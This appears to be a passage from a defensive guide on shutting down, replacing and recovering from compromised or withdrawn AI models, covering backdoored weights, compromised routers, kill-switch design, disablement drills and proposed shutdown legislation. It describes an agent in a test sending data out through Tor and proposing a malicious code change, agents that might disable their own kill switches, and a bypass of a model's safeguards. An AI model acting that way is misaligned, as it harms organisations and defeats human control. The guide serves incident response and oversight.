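| 29 July | Found and shut down another version from the same family, which had little traffic |

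OpenAI also moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" them. Rekeying normally means changing the encryption keys so that old keys no longer open the files. This protects against forgotten scripts and curious employees as well as intruders.

The shutdown that OpenAI reported as complete on 23 July had missed the version found on 29 July. That version had little traffic, so a search for busy servers could easily have overlooked it. A company that relies on other people's models will probably have worse records than OpenAI, and should search its stored files and deployment settings as well as its logs.

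The company in the example should stop every quantized, merged or fine-tuned version of the suspect model, since each may contain the backdoor. A model trained on the suspect's answers is less likely to contain it, but may have learned the hidden behaviour if the trigger appeared in its training examples. The company should keep such a model away from tools and confidential data until someone has tested it.

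### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers at once, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so each organisation has to find and delete its own copies. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) lists this lack of control after release among the reasons safety advocates worry about open models.

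Customers of a hosted model should still be able to block it themselves, because the provider may need days to investigate, may disagree that anything is wrong, or may itself be compromised. A customer's block only needs to stop that customer from using the model. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the British government rejected a national kill switch because blocking a model in one country would not stop others from hosting it elsewhere. That is a good argument against expecting a government to remove a model worldwide, but it has little bearing on whether a company can stop using one.

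### Who decides, and on what evidence

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. The following rules would suit the company in the example.

| Evidence | Action | Who may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| A file in use matches a known malicious digest, or the maker or provider confirms a compromise | Disable the model or provider everywhere | On-call responder |
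| The model repeats a malicious tool call in an isolated test, with no web pages or emails in its input | Disable it everywhere | On-call responder |
| One malicious tool call of unknown cause | Stop that agent and revoke its credentials; suspend the model's tools elsewhere | On-call responder |
| A confirmed change and a failed substitution test | No tools or confidential data until someone explains it | Model's owner |
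| A scanner's flag or an unconfirmed public report | No high-risk actions while the team tries to reproduce it | Model's owner |
| One odd answer or one failed test | Repeat the test | Anyone on the team |

A single malicious call does not justify disabling the model everywhere, because a web page may have manipulated that one agent. Repeating the task without outside text is a fairly good way to distinguish such manipulation from a compromised model, although a backdoor might need that text as its trigger.

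The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which follows NIST's general incident guide, makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. Engineers do the work, the legal team advises, and the communications team is notified. For a temporary stop, the legal team should advise afterwards. The on-call responder can disable the model at once, and the incident commander can review the decision within a few hours. Turning the model back on should require two people, so that an intruder with one stolen account cannot reverse the stop.

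In June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue without having to prove that continuing was safe. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to serious alerts about its own models are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted faster in a similar case. On 28 July 2026, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. AISI reports that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests. The decision was easier than OpenAI's in June because the agent had already acted against an outsider. In both cases, stopping a test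 was also far less disruptive than stopping a service that customers use.

### Keeping the evidence

Blocking a suspect model at the gateway destroys no evidence, so it is better to do that first, then make forensic copies, including copies of the weights, and only then stop the servers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making the copies before containment, but taken literally, this would leave a malicious model in service during the copying. If a server is sending out passwords, the team should cut its network connection first.

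For a downloaded model, the team should keep the exact file, its manifest, the inference software, the launch settings and, if possible, a snapshot of the server's memory. It should store the model where no server can load it. A customer of a hosted model has no weights to keep, and the provider may change the model before anyone can repeat a test, so the requests, raw answers, returned model names and timestamps may be the only evidence left.

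### Refusing requests or using a substitute

Once the company has blocked the model, the gateway can refuse requests for it or send them to a prepared substitute (failover). Refusal is simpler, and staff notice it immediately. It suits work that can wait, such as summarising complaints. Failover keeps a service running but helps only if the substitute doesn't share the suspect component, such as the weights or the router.

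Switching off a model can be dangerous when it is partway through a task or people depend on its answers. An agent stopped after shutting down a database for an upgrade may leave the database offline. A service that sorts urgent messages for a clinic could leave a patient waiting if it simply refused the messages. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) raises the same concern about abrupt shutdowns in power grids and financial systems.

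A suspect model should rarely be allowed to finish its task, because a compromised agent could use the extra time to do harm. The company should decide in advance how to stop each critical task. For example, ordinary software can reverse an unfinished database change, and a nurse can read a clinic's messages until a substitute model is ready. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends systems that keep some functions running when others fail and that pass uncertain cases to a person.

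### False alarms and provoked shutdowns

A simple calculation helps with uncertain alarms. Let p be the probability that the model is compromised, L the loss that stopping it would prevent, and C the cost of stopping it for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

If an unnecessary stop costs $2,000 and a real attack would cost $50,000, the company should stop the model once the probability of an attack exceeds about 4%. If the stop costs $20,000, the threshold rises to about 29%. These costs are guesses, but even rough figures show why an internal tool and a payment service need different rules.

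An attacker could exploit a low threshold for shutdown by forging a security notice or sending requests designed to set off alarms. The aim might be to disrupt the company or to push its requests to a substitute that the attacker controls. Automatic shutdown makes this easier. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Trust3 AI that can disable an agent when its security score falls below a set level. Anyone who can lower the score can disable the agent.

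The company can limit the risk of a forged alarm causing a shutdown by letting automatic rules impose only short, reversible restrictions, such as holding high-risk actions. A person should confirm a full stop, using evidence that an attacker could not have forged in the same way as the alarm. For example, a warning received by email needs confirmation on the provider's own site. Failover should switch only to approved models, so that an attacker cannot provoke a shutdown to bring in an unapproved one.

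### Whether kill switches contain incidents

Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, argues that no single switch exists and that a full stop can do more damage than the incident. Smith, an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, prefers to revoke particular credentials and network paths. This is sound advice when one agent misbehaves, but it works less well when the weights or the provider are suspect, because every agent that uses them may be affected and a dormant backdoor gives no sign of which agent will act next. The company then needs to stop all of them, which it does largely by revoking the same kinds of credentials and network paths.

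Another critic, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, points out in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. According to IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet, but he recommends that companies control the agents they run themselves. Finding every system is a much smaller problem for an organisation with a good inventory than for a government.

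Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes a more serious criticism of CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," Parnes says, and the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Parnes is right, and a fast switch is of little use without monitoring. The company should also know in advance who can stop the model, because monitoring helps little if finding that out takes a day.

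An agent that can escape its limits could disable the switch if it had access to it, a possibility IT Brew also raises. The controls should therefore run on separate systems, under accounts whose credentials no agent can read or create, and agents should not be able to change the logs that record a stop.

### A time budget

Suppose the company's agents send 200 requests a minute to a provider that an attacker has just compromised. The company needs 40 minutes to detect the problem, 15 to decide to block the provider and 5 to apply the block. In those 60 minutes, the agents send 12,000 requests: 8,000 before the company detects the problem, 3,000 while it decides and 1,000 while it applies the block.

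The 40 minutes are realistic for hourly tests that need a second failure. After a change, the next test is 30 minutes away on average, and the repeat follows ten minutes later. This assumes that both tests catch the change.

| Improvement | Minutes saved | Requests saved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 15 minutes | 22.5 | 4,500 | Four times as many tests and false alarms |
| Let the on-call responder decide alone, in 3 minutes | 12 | 2,400 | A few more unnecessary stops |
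| Prepare the gateway rule, so that it takes 1 minute | 4 | 800 | Some engineering work |

Faster detection reduces exposure the most, but giving the responder authority to act is the best place to start because it requires almost no resources. All three changes together would reduce the number of exposed requests to 4,300.

The company can protect its most dangerous actions sooner by having a gateway hold them within a minute of the first failed test. If 2% of requests lead to high-risk actions, this would reduce the number exposed from 240 in the original hour to about 124. With a 1% false-alarm rate, one endpoint would cause an unnecessary ten-minute hold about every four days, which most teams could tolerate.

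The harm from a given number of exposed requests depends on the kind of compromise. A compromised provider could copy all 12,000 prompts, but a backdoor trigger that appears in one request in 100,000 has only about an 11% chance of appearing in any of them. The company's tests would probably miss such a backdoor, and the company would learn of the problem from a public warning. If that warning appears at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday, the agents send another 756,000 requests. Security notices should therefore go to whoever is on call, including at weekends.

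### A disablement drill

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and practical drills that measure response times. In a practical drill, the company can pretend that a harmless test model is compromised. The organisers put the model behind the gateway, on a server and on two laptops. They also make a quantized copy under another name, start an agent with a sub-agent, queue one job and schedule one task. They record all these places without telling the responders, then send an alert outside office hours.

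| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Decision | The on-call responder orders the stop within 5 minutes of opening the alert |
| New requests | The gateway refuses the model within another 5 minutes, from every application and under every name |
| Running agents | Neither the agent nor its sub-agent makes a tool call after 10 minutes |
| Queue and schedule | Neither job starts in the next 24 hours |
| Copies | Responders find all the planted copies, including the renamed one, within 24 hours |
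| Devices | At least 95% report back within 24 hours, and the rest cannot reach company systems |
| Failover | No request reaches the test model through another provider |
| Critical work | Each critical task continues with an approved substitute or a person |
| Evidence | The stored model's digest matches the original, and the logs cover the whole drill |
| Reversal | One person cannot turn the model back on alone |

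The organisers should keep watching after the responders declare success. If the scheduled task still starts at 02:00 using a developer's personal key, the company has failed the drill, even if the responders applied the gateway rule in a minute. The next drill should include that route and take place while the usual administrator is away.

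## Replacing a disabled model and recovering from a compromise

An organisation that has switched off a model needs another way to do its work. If the cause was an attack, the organisation also has to find and repair the damage. In June 2026, many businesses had to find a substitute when Anthropic withdrew two of its models within hours.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model.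 Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

NDTV reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic published its notice at 8:50pm, three and a half hours after the order, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

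Customers who bought the models through another company also lost access. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026)). GitHub removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day (GitHub (2026)). More than seven hours after Anthropic's notice, the web-hosting company Netlify posted a warning about failing requests (Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026)). Until then, anyone who relied on Netlify for news could have been looking for a fault in their own program.

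Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, stayed available. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* describes the immediate impact as limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Ashish Tandon of the security company Indusface told NDTV that the withdrawal was "an operational shock" for Indian businesses. Gartner's view seems more accurate for most companies, since few can rebuild an important process around a new model in three days. Losing a model they had used for a year would have been much worse.

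Nobody had tampered with the models or the service. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same.

The case is therefore good evidence about sudden loss of access, but it did not test recovery from an attack. Customers could safely move to Opus 4.8, which would have been a poor choice if an intruder had controlled Anthropic's systems. They had no reason to replace passwords or distrust the answers they had already received. They also knew exactly when the problem began, which victims of a hidden compromise usually have to work out.

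On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards.

### Substitutes that fail together

A second endpoint for the same model protects against some faults. On 29 July, a problem at an outside provider caused up to 21% of Copilot's Fable 5 requests to fail, while other models kept working. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) announces plans for redundant endpoints, which would help in such a case. They would not have helped on 12 June, when the model disappeared from every endpoint at once.

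Two models can also fail together if they share an intermediary. On 17 June, an invalid configuration change removed most of the leading models from Copilot for 69 minutes, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). Sharing a provider carries a similar risk. Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement for Fable 5, had elevated errors for 42 minutes that same morning, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), and The Next Web (2026) reports errors across several Claude models on 23 June.

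A short calculation shows how much a shared component matters. Let a and b be the chances that each route is down for reasons of its own, and s the chance that something they share is down. If these causes are independent, the chance that both routes are down is

s + (1 − s)ab

If two routes are each down 1% of the time and share no components, the chance that both are down at once is 0.01%. A shared component that is down 0.5% of the time raises that chance to 0.51%, about 50 times as high. Adding a third route through the same component would barely reduce it.

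| Usual model | Substitute | What could make both unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 from Anthropic | Fable 5 through AWS | Withdrawal of the model |
| Fable 5 from Anthropic | Opus 4.8 from Anthropic | An outage or breach at Anthropic |
| Any model through a router | Another maker's model through the same router | A fault or an intruder at the router |
| A hosted open-weight model | The same weights on the organisation's own machines | A backdoor in the weights |
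| Any hosted model | Another maker's model on the organisation's own machines | A fault or an intruder at the organisation's gateway |

A shared component may keep working normally during an attack. If a company suspects one model and switches to another behind the same compromised router, the service recovers but the intruder continues to read every request.

### Preparing a substitute

Suppose a company's coding agents send 200 requests a minute to a hosted copy of Qwen3.8-27B. The company chooses a substitute model made by another company and hosted by a different provider, and connects to it directly.

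The company first has to make its prompts and tools work with the new model. Chandrakant Agrawal of the software company AppSquadz, quoted by NDTV, recommends an abstraction layer, a common internal interface that lets applications change models without a rewrite. The layer can translate message formats, but it cannot make two models behave alike. One might request confirmation before deleting a file, while the other deletes it immediately. The company should therefore keep a tested set of prompts for each model and run complete tasks with the real tools in an isolated environment.

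Capacity is easy to overlook because a substitute handles little traffic until the emergency. If the company receives 200 requests a minute and its contract allows only 50, the queue reaches 9,000 after an hour. Other customers may be moving to the same provider, so reserving capacity is safer than hoping to buy more that day. The company can test the substitute by running it at full load for an hour. Sending it 1% of ordinary traffic all year also helps the company find problems early, such as an expired key or changed message format.

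The substitute needs approval for the same data as the disabled model. When Fable 5 arrived in Copilot, GitHub warned that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas none were kept for Copilot's other Claude models. A company that had promised its clients zero retention could not simply have switched to Fable 5 in an emergency. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check customer commitments, data restrictions and validation requirements before rerouting work, and these checks are much easier to make before the first model fails.

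Some tasks won't have an adequate substitute. Gartner recommends ranking processes by how critical, autonomous, reversible and dependent on the model they are, then deciding which can move to another model, which should pause and which should go back to people. It also warns against relying on a vendor's automatic fallback to make these decisions. The coding company might keep code suggestions running on the weaker model, hold routine refactoring for a week and have engineers handle production changes themselves. The length of the outage matters too. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients. The firm might manage without it for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous.

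Mondaq suggests using older models where they are good enough, because governments are more likely to order the shutdown of new and powerful ones. This is sensible protection against shutdown orders, but an older model is no less likely to contain a backdoor. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests that companies use a mix of leading, older and open-weight models and run some of them on their own machines. A local model can also do work that hosted models refuse, as Hugging Face found when it analysed an intrusion into its systems.

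Customers cannot count on compensation. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company can suspend a service that the law prohibits and is not liable for the consequences. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and some insurance policies cover lost business when computer systems fail.

### Finding and repairing the damage

A substitute model restores the service, but an attacker may still have passwords or access to a machine, or may have left altered code in place. Once the suspect model or route is off and the evidence is safe, the incident team can work through six steps. The third should begin within minutes for any powerful credential, even if the first two are incomplete.

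1. Set the exposure period. It starts at the last time that the team can show the component was clean, and ends when tests confirm that the last route to it is closed. The date of the first alarm is usually too late a start.
2. Find every affected system. Greenberg Traurig's advice for the June withdrawal works here too. It tells companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and test environments, and to ask whether any supplier still sends requests to the suspended model.
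3. Replace every credential that the model or router could have seen. Revoke the old one as well as issuing a new one, keep the new one off the suspect route, and search the logs for use of the old one.
4. Review the code and actions produced in the period. Start with anything that is hard to reverse or still running, such as payments, new accounts, permission changes, installed packages and deployed code.
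5. Rebuild any machine that loaded a malicious file or ran a malicious command. Use a system image from before the exposure period, because malware can survive an attempt to clean it up and may also be in recent backups.
6. Notify the people affected, along with the provider, the hub or the router's operator. The legal team should start early. European data-protection law, for example, generally allows 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the regulator.

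Suppose a team's coding agents use a router, and its operator announces an intrusion on 10 November. The operator believes the intruder arrived on 3 November, but can show only that the servers were clean when it rebuilt them on 20 October. The team therefore reviews three weeks of requests instead of one, which is 42,000 requests at 2,000 a day.

The team searches the gateway's logs and finds 38 different passwords and keys in the requests and answers. It revokes them all, along with its key for the router and the provider key it had stored there. It starts with a cloud administrator's key, because an intruder could use that to create more credentials.

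The answers also contained 9,000 tool calls. Most read files or ran tests on isolated machines, but 300 of them installed packages, changed permissions or sent code to a shared project. At five minutes each, reviewing those 300 takes 25 hours. One call installed a package that nobody on the team recognises. The provider's record of that answer names a different package, so something changed the answer between the provider and the team. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider would have had no record to compare.

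The team rebuilds the machine that installed the package and any others that ran it. It also repeats the tests on all code accepted during the three weeks, because the router could have faked the results. Nothing suggests a fault in the model itself, so the team can use it again that afternoon by connecting directly to the provider.

A backdoor in a model on the team's own server would require different work.

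| | Compromised router | Backdoored local model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of exposure | The router's last confirmed clean state | The first time a server loaded the file |
| Credentials to replace | Those in requests and answers, and any stored with the router | Those that the agents could read, if the agents could also send data out |
| What to review first | Tool calls with lasting effects | Outputs that followed the trigger, if the team knows it |
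| Machines to rebuild | Those that ran an altered command | Those that ran a malicious command, or loaded a file containing malicious code |
| Safe replacement | The same model by another route | A model without the suspect weights |
| Who else needs to know | The provider, and other customers through the operator | The hub, the publisher and users of derived models |

The exposure period for a local model could last many months, but the digests recorded at each load show which servers used the file and when. If researchers have published the trigger, the team can search its logs for the phrase and close variants. The router's customers can't narrow their search this way, because an intruder could have altered any answer.

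The damage also depends on what the local model could do. If it summarised complaints without tools or network access, the team would mainly have to check the summaries that led to decisions. If it ran a coding agent with internet access, the clean-up could be larger than for the router, because the agent may have read files that never appeared in a prompt.

### When a model or provider may return

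The pressure to restore a familiar service is strong, so the company should set the conditions before an incident.

| Condition | Local model | Hosted model or router |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is known | The team knows who altered the file, or at least where the change entered | The operator explains how the intruder got in, what changed and how it closed the route |
| The component is the right one | A new approved digest | A checked endpoint, new credentials and a current list of subcontractors |
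| The tests pass again | All approval tests, plus one for the fault that caused the incident | The same tests, plus a substitution test |
| Limited traffic reveals no problem | Low-risk work first, without tools | Low-risk work first, without confidential data |
| Someone accepts the risk | A named owner signs, and a second person turns the model on | The same |

Learning the cause of the compromise is the hardest condition to meet before using the provider again. If a provider says only that it has "resolved the issue", a customer cannot tell whether the intruder still has a way in. Until then, the owner may allow the provider to be used with public or invented data, but confidential work should wait or move elsewhere permanently.

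A closed incident notice is weak evidence that a service is ready. Netlify marked its Fable 5 notice as resolved on 15 June, about two weeks before the model came back.

Fable 5 also shows why a model should be retested when it returns, even under the same name. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It stopped that technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained of worse performance. A company that relied on its test results from 9 June would have missed the change.

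Returning a small share of traffic first can reveal problems that the tests do not cover. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 at random, 3,000 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The company with 200 requests a minute could collect that many in five hours by returning 5% of its traffic. A dormant backdoor could easily stay hidden for longer, so the owner should restore access to tools and sensitive data later than ordinary work.

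Someone also has to switch the applications back. Cosmic told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any work it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they switched it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to record when they suspended a model and which substitute they used. Without that record, a temporary substitute can stay in service for months without proper approval.

### Shutdown orders from governments

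The June order relied on a law designed to control exports. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a specific power to shut down AI systems. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.

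The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, loss of control, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records and, where practicable, tell users how the order affects them. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

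Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

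Supporters of the bill argue that developers have no legal duty to be able to stop their most powerful systems, and that the government needs a clear process for ordering them to do so. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) calls the use of export law in June awkward and says the bill addresses both that episode and the Hugging Face attack. But neither fits the bill's text well. A narrow way around a model's safeguards does not obviously count as a covered incident, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, which the definition excludes.

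Tampering is not on the list either. A backdoored model could qualify because of the damage it caused or because it hid its actions, but by then many customers would already have suffered. The revenue threshold also excludes small providers, and a shutdown order to a developer would not stop other people from running copies of an open-weight model.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued in June that recalling models over narrow safeguard failures would halt almost every new release in the industry. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene at all, because large companies might shape the rules to keep competitors out. Mondaq objects that users abroad can lose an important service because of another country's decision.

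The bill addresses some of these concerns. It calls for proportionate action, a report to Congress, and consideration of backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when the department writes the rules. However, an appeal would not pause an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department five days to respond, with silence counting as a refusal, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review ended. The company could also go to court, but its customers would need a working substitute in the meantime.
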